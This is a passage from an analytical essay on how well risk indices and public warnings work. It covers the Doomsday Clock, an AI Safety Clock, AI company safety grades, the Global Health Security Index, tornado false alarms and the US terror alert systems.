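| 2010 | 6 minutes | +60 | Arms talks, Copenhagen climate conference |
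| 2012 | 5 minutes | −60 | Little progress on weapons or climate |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | −120 | New weapons programmes, climate change |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | −30 | Greater danger, no adequate response |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | −30 | Nuclear risk, climate, misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | −20 | The same, and leaders' rejection of negotiation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | −10 | War in Ukraine |
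| 2025 | 89 seconds | −1 | Failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | −4 | Rivalry between great powers, collapsing agreements |

The Doomsday Clock is now only 8% as far from midnight as it was in 1991. After the South Asian nuclear tests of 1998, the Bulletin moved it 300 seconds closer, more than three times what is now left. In 2026 the Bulletin moved it four seconds closer, although its reasons included three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, record levels of carbon dioxide, and the lack of any plan to prevent "mirror life", synthetic bacteria that might evade the normal controls on growth. A second must now represent more danger than it did in 1998, since otherwise the 1998 tests would have been 75 times as bad as all of these combined.

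A more charitable reading is that each move represents a share of the distance left to midnight. The move after the 1998 tests covered 36% of that distance, and the 2015 move covered 40%. On this reading, a repeat of the 1998 tests would take the hands from 85 seconds to about 55, and the board would never run out of room. But the moves since 2020 are small even in proportion, at 17%, 10%, 1% and 4%. Either the world has been deteriorating more slowly than it did in 1998, which is hard to reconcile with the board's statements, or the board is making smaller moves to save room for later ones.

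This is saturation, the problem that kept the strongest pupils in Texas from pulling ahead. Lemonick anticipated it in 2016, when the clock stood at three minutes to midnight and he wondered whether the board would soon have to advance the hands in seconds. When the board moved them by a single second in 2025, the Bulletin said that even so small a move should be taken as a sign of "extreme danger". It was asking readers to attend to the level and ignore the size of the change. That is sensible advice for a scale that is nearly used up, but the clock will then do little to show how much worse one bad year is than another.

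The Doomsday Clock has little room to show worsening risk, largely because Langsdorf chose its starting time by eye. She set it at seven minutes to midnight, which left less than 1% of a twelve-hour dial for bad news. Her drawing showed only a section of the dial, so in 1991 the board had to put the minute hand outside the part she had drawn. In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Rühle (2017) describes an American professor whose students designed their own clocks. Many resented the physicists' choice of the last quarter of an hour and argued for starting at nine, ten or eleven o'clock.

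### What the number refers to

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' FAQ, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, calls the Doomsday Clock "a metaphor" and a reminder of perils. A version of this FAQ on Middle East Transparent says that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and that its keepers study past events and existing trends. When a journalist pointed out in 2015 that the world had not ended after 68 years of warnings, panel members replied that they were "not in the business of forecasting".

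The board's statements are less careful. In both 2015 and 2016 it warned that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", and in 2026 it wrote that delay had increased the probability of catastrophe. These are vague claims about the future, so a reader who takes the clock's hands as a rough guide to probability is only slightly mistaken.

The Clock does not behave like a probability, however. An article in The Conversation in 2015 gives a simple estimate of the chance of nuclear war, 1.4% a year, with a 95% range from 0.036% to 5.1%. These figures follow from a standard rule. Begin by treating every possible yearly probability as equally likely, and suppose that the probability never changes. After n years without a war, the estimate is

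1 / (n + 2)

After 70 years without war, the rule put the risk at 1/72, or 1.4%, in 2015. By 2026, after 81 years, the estimate had fallen to 1.2%, while the Clock had moved from three minutes to midnight to 85 seconds. The two measures don't contradict each other, because the rule is based only on the absence of war, and *The Conversation*'s article warns that its own figure rests on suspect assumptions. The article prefers the description "unacceptably high" to a falsely precise figure. It says the Clock's hands show how urgent the situation feels to the people who set them, not time, probability or distance.

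Lemonick agrees that the Clock measures worry, and adds that the threats it covers unfold at different speeds. A nuclear war could be over within hours, whereas the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt even in the worst case, so "one minute" could represent anything from a day to a hundred years. Worry may still be worth measuring. A writer for Inverse compares the board to an aeronautical engineer in the next seat on a plane who suddenly starts looking for a parachute. The passenger would be wise to pay attention, even without learning anything about the odds of a crash.

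The comparison works only if the experts have the relevant expertise, and Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, doubts that they do. A physicist who can design a bomb knows a great deal about what it would do to a city, but may know no more than anyone else about whether a president would use it. This objection was stronger when physicists ran the Clock, but it still has some force now that the board includes policy specialists, because no expert of any kind has a record of predicting nuclear wars.

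Rühle also accuses the keepers of advocacy. In January 2010 they moved the hands back a minute, in his view because they expected great things of President Obama and wanted to encourage him. The Bulletin's own reasons were the Copenhagen climate conference and talks on a new arms treaty. The two sides signed the treaty that April, so the optimism was reasonable, but the Bulletin had moved the hands partly on a forecast. Rühle quotes Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist, as observing that only nuclear tests and formal arms control seemed to move the hands. This is overstated, because the Bulletin also cited the wars in Vietnam and Kashmir in 1968, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1981 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1990.

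The case against the widened remit is stronger. Rühle questions whether cyberattacks and climate change belong in the same index as nuclear war, and thinks combining them has blurred the message. It has also made the settings hard to compare, because adding a danger can move the hands closer to midnight but never further away. The 1991 setting of 17 minutes took no account of climate change, which was already under way, while the 2026 setting of 85 seconds covers climate change, engineered microbes and artificial intelligence as well as nuclear weapons. A defender could answer that the total danger is what matters, and that nobody could have built mirror bacteria in 1953. This is a fair reply for new technologies, but not for dangers that already existed and were left out, such as climate change in 1991.

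### The Clock as data

Two studies have nevertheless used the Clock's settings as a variable, each to represent something different. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, used them as a proxy for public fear and asked whether that fear made Americans save less. People save for old age and for their heirs, and a nuclear war would leave them with neither. In his model, a person who expects to be alive in a given year with probability q multiplies the weight given to that year's spending by q, so a greater threat of war acts like greater impatience.

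He tested this on annual US data from 1948 to 1979 with an equation of the form

saving ratio = a + (effects of income, wealth and unemployment) + b × minutes to midnight

where the saving ratio is private saving as a share of disposable income plus the profits that companies retained. Adding the effects of the current and previous years' settings, b came to about 0.0017. The ten minutes between the most and least threatening settings of the period would then account for 1.7 percentage points of saving, when the average ratio was 10.2%. Slemrod also asked whether so large an effect was believable. In a simple model with two stages of life about thirty years apart, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a nuclear war between them reduced saving by anything from less than 1 point to about 3, depending on how willing people were to shift spending from one stage to the other. Polls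 made such fears plausible. In 1981, 76% of Americans thought war was likely within a few years.

There was a mismatch between the two series, since the Clock made the 1970s look much safer than the 1950s but Americans had saved no more. Slemrod's remedy was to multiply the threat by the number of Soviet long-range missiles and bombers:

threat = (17 − minutes to midnight) × Soviet weapons

The fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.45 to 0.65. The remedy is reasonable, because a war in 1975 would have killed more people than one in 1955, but it also greatly changed the estimated effect on saving. Between 1979 and 1981, the Bulletin moved the clock from nine minutes to four. A move of that size would reduce saving by 0.8 points according to the first equation, and by 3.9 points according to the revised equation with weapons at their 1979 level.

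The larger problem is that the hands moved only eight times in those 32 years. Slemrod thought that such infrequent movement would make the true effect look smaller than it was. It also left him with closer to nine observations than 32, so any other influence that rose in the 1960s and fell in the 1970s could have produced the same pattern. He controlled for several, including the share of people in late middle age and the tax on capital, and most of the results survived, but he did not consider them conclusive. Slemrod had arbitrarily chosen 17 minutes to midnight to represent no threat, and the Bulletin set the clock to exactly that in 1991. His results implied that Americans would then start saving much more, but household saving fell over the 1990s, usually explained by the booming stock market.

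The second study appeared in the Bulletin itself in 2025. Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig compared the Clock's settings with causes of death in the United States, using figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Global Burden of Disease project. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where both work, settings closer to midnight were associated with higher death rates from Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders, and with lower rates from cancer, HIV and diabetes.

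I find the second list more instructive than the first. Deaths from HIV fell because effective drugs arrived in the mid-1990s, and Alzheimer's deaths rose as the population aged and doctors diagnosed the disease more often. The Clock happened to advance over the same period. Between 1991 and 2026, its yearly setting has a correlation of −0.94 with the calendar year, so it will correlate strongly with almost anything that rose or fell steadily over those decades. The statisticians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in 1974 how easily such correlations mislead. When they compared pairs of unrelated series that each drifted at random, a standard test indicated a relationship about three-quarters of the time.

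Comparing changes can guard against this, for example by asking whether suicides rose more in the years just after the hands moved than in other years. Sinclair described the study as "a first step, with the inherent limitations thereof", and Silbersweig expects the influences to run in several directions. The summary under Discover magazine's headline, *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* (Smaglik, 2025), links health to people's awareness of global challenges, but the clock's settings show what the board thought, not what the people who died had been aware of.

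### Does Goodhart's law apply?

People optimise an index only if somebody gains by improving it. No government receives money or loses office because of the Doomsday Clock. The nearest thing to lobbying in the Bulletin's own history of the Clock comes from an episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary*. In it, the US secretary of state tries to protect the president's chances of re-election by talking the Bulletin out of moving the hands forward, but fails.

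Goodhart's law also requires an observed regularity that can collapse under pressure, as the Bank of England's money equation did. The Doomsday Clock has never had one, because the catastrophe that midnight represents has never happened, so there was no observed relation between the Clock's setting and the danger for pressure to weaken. An index can be a poor measure without anyone having put pressure on it. The Clock's faults date from its first cover, and attributing them to Goodhart's law would obscure their cause.

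The people who set the hands also face other pressures, including publicity. The Bulletin describes itself as "at our core" a media organisation, and Lemonick remarks that most people never think about the magazine, while every move of the hands makes headlines around the world. In 1982 Slemrod suspected that the editors preferred rare, large moves because these had more impact. The moves have since become more frequent and much smaller. The Bulletin moved the hands 17 times in the sixty years before 2007 and ten times in the twenty years from 2007 to 2026.

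Publicity may also push the hands towards midnight, but the moves alone cannot settle this, because a worsening world would push them the same way and the board has shown that it can deliver good news. In 1991 its directors argued over how far back to move the hands, and chose a setting beyond the range drawn on the clock. The strongest hint of bias is in how the board treated two climate conferences. In 2010 it counted Copenhagen, which produced no binding treaty, as a reason to move the hands back. In January 2016, after both the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran, it left them at three minutes to midnight. Lemonick reports that the board wanted to see whether countries kept their Paris promises. That is a reasonable explanation, but it would have applied to Copenhagen too. Two decisions are too few to prove a bias, and the board of 2016 may have learned from the earlier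 disappointment.

A wider remit and a short scale make matters worse. With more dangers on the list, there is nearly always one that has grown since last January. Each forward move then leaves less room for the next. None of this requires bad faith, or any desire to make a number go up. The board also bears no cost if it is wrong, since no event short of the end of the world could show that 85 seconds was too few. (Whether people still pay attention is a separate problem, and the statement for 2026 complains that the major powers did not heed the one before.)

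### A second clock, for artificial intelligence

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, borrowed the Doomsday Clock's design in September 2024 for an AI Safety Clock. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight, could do significant harm. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* lists three factors that bring midnight closer: sophistication, or how well AI systems reason and solve problems; autonomy, or how far they can act without human input; and execution, or how much they can do in the physical world through robots, infrastructure or weapons. Regulation and companies' own safety policies can slow the clock or move it back.

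IMD's clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD moved it forward by three minutes in December 2024 (IMD 2024) and later by another two. In September 2025 IMD moved it four minutes, to 20 minutes to midnight, which was the largest single move so far, according to IMD (2025). The latest setting IMD gives is 18 minutes, from March 2026. The reasons in IMD (2026) included the release of four leading AI models within 25 days, the spread of AI agents through ordinary office software, and a Pentagon strategy to become an "AI-first warfighting force". IMD moved the clock forward even though the European Union had begun to enforce its AI law during the same months.

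IMD presents its approach as more rigorous than the guesses of famous people. A dashboard follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and staff combine what it collects with expert opinion. Because the dashboard is proprietary, outsiders cannot check whether they would also arrive at 18. Scanning the news can also mislead, because the volume of news about AI grows with public interest as well as with danger.

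The three factors behind IMD's clock all describe what AI systems can do. Capabilities rarely go backwards, so the hands will keep moving forward unless regulation improves faster than the technology. The clock started four times as far from midnight as Langsdorf set the Doomsday Clock, and it covered 11 minutes, more than a third of that distance, in its first 18 months. At that pace it would reach midnight around August 2028. IMD makes no such prediction and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery without knowing whether a ticket exists, but it will still have to slow the hands, reverse them, or announce that midnight has come.

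IMD said in advance what might move the hands next, which the Bulletin seldom does. Its list includes AI agents that work continuously across several organisations with hardly any supervision, and leading models that plan over long periods or coordinate with other AI systems. Readers could later check whether these things happened and whether the hands moved accordingly.

### Grades for AI companies

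A measure like the Doomsday Clock rates whole civilisations, so nobody in particular has to answer for the result. When an index grades named organisations, each of them can do something about its grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which describes its purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

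For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave letter grades in six domains covering 37 indicators: ten on information sharing, nine on current harms, six on risk assessment, and four each on safety frameworks, governance and existential safety (preparation for AI that might escape control). The grades convert to numbers on the American university scale: 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F.

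| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
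| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D− | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 of a point. It now shares a C with Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 less. A company just below a boundary has more to gain from a slight improvement than one in the middle of a band. English hospitals had a similar incentive when a patient's wait approached the four-hour target.

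The three leading companies all did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety. Publishing a policy is far easier than working out how to control a system more capable than its makers, so a company under pressure would probably start with publishing. If the six domains count equally, a company that raised its information sharing grade from D to B+ and changed nothing else would gain about 0.38 points, enough to lift xAI from an F to a D. This might not count as gaming, because the institute wants companies to be open for its own sake, and openness lets outsiders find faults. But the overall grade would have risen without any AI system becoming safer. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

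The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment of AI companies, in 2024, covered six companies. The highest grade was a C, for Anthropic, and the others received a D+ or lower. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on an online forum, quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". For the December 2025 edition, five leading companies answered the survey for the first time. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), calls this a win for transparency.

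But the companies retreated from more demanding commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached certain dangers. The panel called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Those four companies still hold the top four places in the index, and Meta's grade went up.

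Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one received a higher grade, three stayed the same and four fell. If companies were optimising the index hard, their grades should have risen. It looks more like they take the marks that are easy to get and ignore the rest. The experts may also have become stricter as the technology advanced, in which case a company could have improved and still received a lower grade. The institute publishes the evidence behind the grades, so a reader with enough time could go through the indicators and see which had changed. There is not yet any outcome to test the overall grade against.

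### The countries best prepared for an epidemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit group, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic tested it. The index, researched by the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to political and environmental risk. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country from public information. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

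Covid-19 reached both countries early the next year. In February 2020, while American cases were still few, President Trump showed the ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the United States was ready. Both countries went on to report some of the highest death rates among rich nations.

Haider and colleagues compared the scores with how countries fared in the pandemic's first months in a paper in *Epidemiology and Infection* (2020). If the index measured readiness, countries with higher scores should have detected their first case sooner and had fewer deaths. The scores barely predicted how quickly a country found its first case, which depended mainly on how much travel it had from China. The correlation between score and deaths per million people was 0.31, so higher-scoring countries tended to have slightly more deaths. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between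 countries, the score had no significant effect on deaths, while having more people over 65 was clearly associated with more deaths.

The raw comparison was unfair partly because rich countries, which score well, have old populations, and Covid-19 killed mostly the old. Rich countries also test more and register deaths more completely, which explains part of their higher reported mortality. In *BMJ Global Health* (2023), Ledesma and colleagues, a team that included some of the index's creators, tried to correct for both problems. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and adjusted them for each country's age structure. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower mortality. This result appeared with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The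 Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported Covid-19 deaths.

So the index may have measured something real that the early comparisons missed, though the evidence is fragile and comes partly from people with a stake in it. The overall score also hid a warning sign, because the edition that ranked the United States first overall ranked it 175th out of 195 countries for access to health care. In an average, high scores for laboratories and emergency plans can offset a low score for access, but that doesn't help a sick person who puts off seeing a doctor because of the cost.

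The index made a poor early showing because it counted capacities that a government might not use. Goodhart's law doesn't explain the result, since governments had only a few months between publication and the pandemic, too little time to reshape their health systems around 140 questions, and no reward for doing so. Later editions are more exposed to Goodhart's law, because ministers now know the questions and a written plan earns marks even if nobody has rehearsed it.

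## Why people heed or ignore repeated warnings

Even an accurate index has no effect if the people who see it do not act on it. Critics of the Doomsday Clock fear that the public has stopped listening after so many years of warnings, like the farmers in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Whether people are wrong to ignore a warning depends on how often such warnings are right and on what they would have to give up to heed it.

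### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Suppose that danger is present on 1 day in 100, and that an alarm sounds on 90% of dangerous days and 9% of safe ones. In 10,000 days there will be 100 dangerous days, 90 of them with an alarm, and 9,900 safe days, 891 of them with an alarm. The chance of danger when the alarm sounds is therefore

90 / (90 + 891) ≈ 9%

This alarm is quite good, since a warning raises the probability of danger ninefold and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. Yet 91% of its warnings are false. The share of warnings that no event follows is called the *false alarm ratio*. It is easy to confuse with the share of safe days on which the alarm sounds, which is 9% here. The false alarm ratio is high because safe days far outnumber dangerous ones, and most warnings of rare events have the same problem.

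Whether a 9% chance justifies action depends on two amounts, the cost of protection (C) and the loss it would prevent (L). Protection pays when

probability of danger > C / L

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, judged people's decisions by the rule that they should protect themselves when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss (C/L). Somebody who must spend $1,000 to prevent a $5,000 loss needs a probability above 20%, and can reasonably ignore this alarm every time. Somebody who can avoid being killed by spending ten minutes in a basement should go down at once. The alarm helps only people whose C/L is between 0.1% and 9%. People with a lower C/L should protect themselves every day, and those with a higher one should never do so.

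An alarm that sounds every day leaves the probability of the event at its original 1%. People lose nothing by ignoring the alarm, but they would be wrong to conclude that they are safe. Precautions are still worthwhile for anyone whose C/L (the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would prevent) is below 1%.

People also ignore warnings for reasons that have little to do with this calculation. One is habituation. People respond less to a signal as it becomes familiar, which could happen even if every alarm were accurate. A nurse in Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed 158 people in 2011, told Davies (2011), in *Do we warn too much*, that warnings and sirens came so often that "we're, like, tone deaf". Another reason is distrust. False alarms can lower people's opinion of whoever issues the warning, perhaps further than the record justifies. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of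 Alarms* describes a town called Carnation where the evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake, and each time the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

A warning can also fail because it gives people no action to take. Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, made this complaint about terrorism alerts that produce only vague dread. People may fully believe such a warning and still carry on as before. A more accurate warning should reduce distrust, but it would not help people who don't know how to respond.

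These explanations are hard to distinguish using anecdotes. The nurse may have become habituated to the sirens, or may have correctly concluded that most were not followed by a tornado. Davies knew of no studies of "warning fatigue" about tornadoes, although two economists had published a study of false alarms two years earlier.

### Tornado warnings in the field

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare places with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they found 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

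Forecasters can lower the false alarm ratio by warning less readily, but then more tornadoes will strike without warning. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time (how far ahead a warning comes) had effects of about the same size on casualties, so they doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by trading one for the other. The service nevertheless seems to have traded lead time for fewer false alarms. It judges its forecasters partly on the false alarm ratio, which makes it a target. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report in *Cry Wolf Effect* that the ratio has fallen since 2012, but so have the average lead time and the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect.

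*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of what people did when they heard a tornado warning, which casualty figures do not record. The 804 respondents were in places that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning, in most cases within the past month. Those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The study estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

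Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the sampled households responded. The interviews covered 17 weather events, each in one area, so the false alarm ratio took at most 17 different values. Any other difference between those areas could also have affected the result. Two of the events were false alarms. They would have raised the local ratio, because it included the year of the event, and given residents less to shelter from.

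Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,160 people online in the south-eastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had taken action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds about 1% higher for each percentage point in their estimate of the false alarm rate. But so were people who thought the alerts were more accurate. Perhaps people who pay attention to the weather notice more mistakes and also take more precautions, in which case the false alarms did not cause the precautions.

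The respondents also felt differently from Aesop's farmers. After a false alarm they mostly reported relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning. Some 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, although 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. These are intentions, which are easy to state, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about recent behaviour.

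Both surveys found that people have little idea how often the warnings are wrong. The south-eastern respondents put their false alarm ratio at 39% on average, when it was about 88%, and their guesses did not correlate with the true figures. Nearly two-thirds of the people interviewed by telephone rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10. So if the ratio affects behaviour, it probably does not do so through a conscious estimate. Habituation could explain an effect that people don't notice, but it should depend on how many warnings they have heard, and that number made no difference in the south-eastern surveys.

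The evidence therefore supports a false alarm effect, though its size is uncertain. The finding about deaths matters most because it does not rely on anyone's memory, but it is also the least direct evidence.

### Sixty nights of road salt

An experimenter can change the false alarm ratio while keeping the weather the same. LeClerc had 388 students play the manager of a company that salts roads, and analysed the results for 354 of them. On each of 60 nights they saw a forecast temperature and decided whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

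Most of the students also received advice from a computer program. LeClerc set it to recommend salt at a different chance of frost for each group, and also told half of the advised students the chance of frost. The costs in the table are nightly averages, calculated from the chance of frost rather than the temperature that followed, so that lucky guesses did not count.

| Chance of frost at which the program advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Cost with advice alone | Cost with advice and stated chance |
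|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Lowering the program's false alarm ratio from 68% to 53% meant missing 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Students trusted the program slightly more when it gave fewer false alarms, but at the 40% setting they followed its advice no more closely than students who had never seen it would have by chance. Moving from the 20% setting to the 30% setting made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, concludes that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions.

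Stating the chance of frost helped more. At the 20% setting, it saved about $59 a night, and students followed the advice more often. Students told only to salt the roads could not tell a 21% chance from a 50% one, and may have taken every warm night as a sign of bad advice.

The students were not very good at the task. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, less than the average in any group that received only advice. Some students did salt every night, presumably to make sure of a cash prize, and LeClerc excluded them. In an earlier version of the game, 25 of the program's 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed it for an average of only three nights before giving up on it.

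In that earlier version, stating the probability also had a drawback. When the chance of frost was about 17% to 23%, and salting was still just worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. People can take a low probability as a reason to do nothing, which is a serious problem for warnings about unlikely disasters.

The experiment shows that false alarms can affect decisions when everything else is equal, but it tested a narrow range of false-alarm ratios. All four were below the 75% typical of tornado warnings, and none was low enough to show how people treat an alarm that is usually right. Participants also played only sixty rounds of a game for a few dollars, which is a poor imitation of hearing sirens for years.

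### The colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the United States introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a permanent public index of the risk of terrorist attack. It had five colours, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe), and started at yellow. The Department of Homeland Security's chronology of changes lists five nationwide moves to orange, all between September 2002 and December 2003, which lasted 93 days in total. Later changes applied only to particular industries, such as finance in New York and Washington in 2004. Air travel went to orange in August 2006, with a few days at red for flights from Britain, and was still at orange in November 2010, according to the department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

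The national level never fell to blue or green. It was yellow for about 97% of the system's nine years, so on most days most people learned nothing new from it.

Distrust made matters worse. Shapiro and Cohen, in *Color Bind* (2007), cite a survey from August 2004, three months before a presidential election, in which 38% of likely voters believed that the government might use the alerts for political reasons. They add that none of the eight orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Those alerts were not necessarily false alarms, because a terrorism alert, unlike a tornado warning, may prevent the event it warns of. Extra guards may have deterred attackers, but neither the public nor, in most cases, the government could know, so nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio for the alerts.

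The alerts also gave people very little to do. An advisory that accompanied the orange alert of May 2003 listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID on their telephones. Much like LeClerc, Shapiro and Cohen reason that people will protect themselves only if they expect the burden of doing so to be smaller than the loss. A government can persuade them by sharing details of the threat or by earning enough trust that they take its word, but Shapiro and Cohen think the system did neither.

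In 2009 the US government asked a task force of officials and outside experts to review the colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System. The task force found "indifference" to the system at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. It thought the system had worked reasonably well for police forces, local governments and companies, which had written plans for each level. Its members were evenly split on whether to keep the colours but agreed that the level rose more easily than it fell. They proposed that any raised level should drop back automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that, when the task force presented its report, a council member complained that New York and Washington had been "in a permanent orange" since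 2001, which undermined the importance of the status. The task force had 60 days and relied on its members' experience and interviews with experts, so its conclusions are informed judgements rather than measurements of how the public behaved.

The replacement, in 2011, followed much of this advice. The National Terrorism Advisory System began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a specific one. Salisbury University's *Homeland Security* explains that each alert would recommend steps to take and carry an end date. The government then issued no alerts for at least four years, a period that included the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. Grossman's *The Problem of Warning* (2015) calls the new system "equally broken". Issuing no alerts is not a fault if no threat deserved one, but people learn as little from a system that never issues an alert as from one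 that always has an alert in force. In December 2015 the department added a lower level, the "bulletin", for general trends that did not meet the standard for an alert (ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System*, 2015). The government had to choose between too many warnings and too few, a trade-off that also arose in LeClerc's program.

### Does anyone respond to the Doomsday Clock?

The Doomsday Clock has the terror alert's weaknesses in a more extreme form. It has no setting that means "safe", and its hands have barely moved since 2020. The false alarm ratio for warnings of human extinction will also always be 100%, however great the danger has been, because people can only calculate it if they have survived.

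Some critics want the Bulletin to retire the Doomsday Clock. An article in The Conversation (2018) argues that an image of time running out makes disaster seem inevitable and encourages despair, when the problems demand political effort. It adds that people convinced they are under threat may more readily accept a pre-emptive attack. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), a reporter who had followed the announcements for ten years admitted to feeling "numb and cynical".

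Alexandra Bell, the head of the Bulletin, replied in that article that people clearly respond to the symbol, and she doubted that a plain statement from scientists would reach as many of them. Joseph Cirincione, who worked on nuclear policy for decades, said that others had tried to create a rival and that "none of them have come close to the traction of the Clock". But he shares some of the reporter's unease, saying that "you’re afraid the metric loses its power" when it is so close to midnight.

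Bell and Cirincione mainly defend the Clock's ability to attract attention, while the critics ask what people do afterwards. The historian Alex Wellerstein separates the two in *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?* (Kelvey, 2023). He thinks press coverage is a reasonable measure of success for a communication tool, and by that measure the Clock succeeds. But he said "it never has" produced public outcry or radical change. He also points out that no single campaign has ever fixed a global problem.

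Very little of this debate rests on data. Bell said that traffic to the Bulletin's website was up, which is measurable, but the article gives no figures, and more visits would not show that anyone had changed their mind. The reporter's numbness is one person's experience. The article in The Conversation does not measure fatalism; it makes an argument and notes that people search Google for what happens when the clock reaches midnight. The day after the Bulletin moved the hands in January 2018, YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 American adults what effect they expected this to have on politicians around the world. Their answers could show how much influence the public thinks the Clock has, but not whether it actually influences politicians.

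No published study appears to have tested whether seeing the Doomsday Clock changes what people believe or do about the danger. The studies that compared its settings with saving and with death rates used only national totals. The Clock's effect on readers would be fairly easy to test, though its influence on a treaty would be hard to isolate. A researcher could give half a sample the Bulletin's annual statement with the Clock and the other half the same statement without it, then compare their beliefs and actions some weeks later. Repeating this over several years would show whether the response was fading.

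The Doomsday Clock's hands may be in the right place even if people have grown numb to its warnings. Daniel Zimmer, a researcher on existential risk, told Kelvey that it was "not wrong in itself for the clock’s hands to be stuck where they are". The panel on terror alerts wanted levels to fall automatically because specific threats pass. If the board that sets the Doomsday Clock adopted that rule, it would sometimes announce an improvement that had not happened.

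Habituation and distrust may also matter less here than the lack of anything useful to do. The rule about C/L assumes that protection works, as salt does on ice. When it only reduces the danger, the rule becomes

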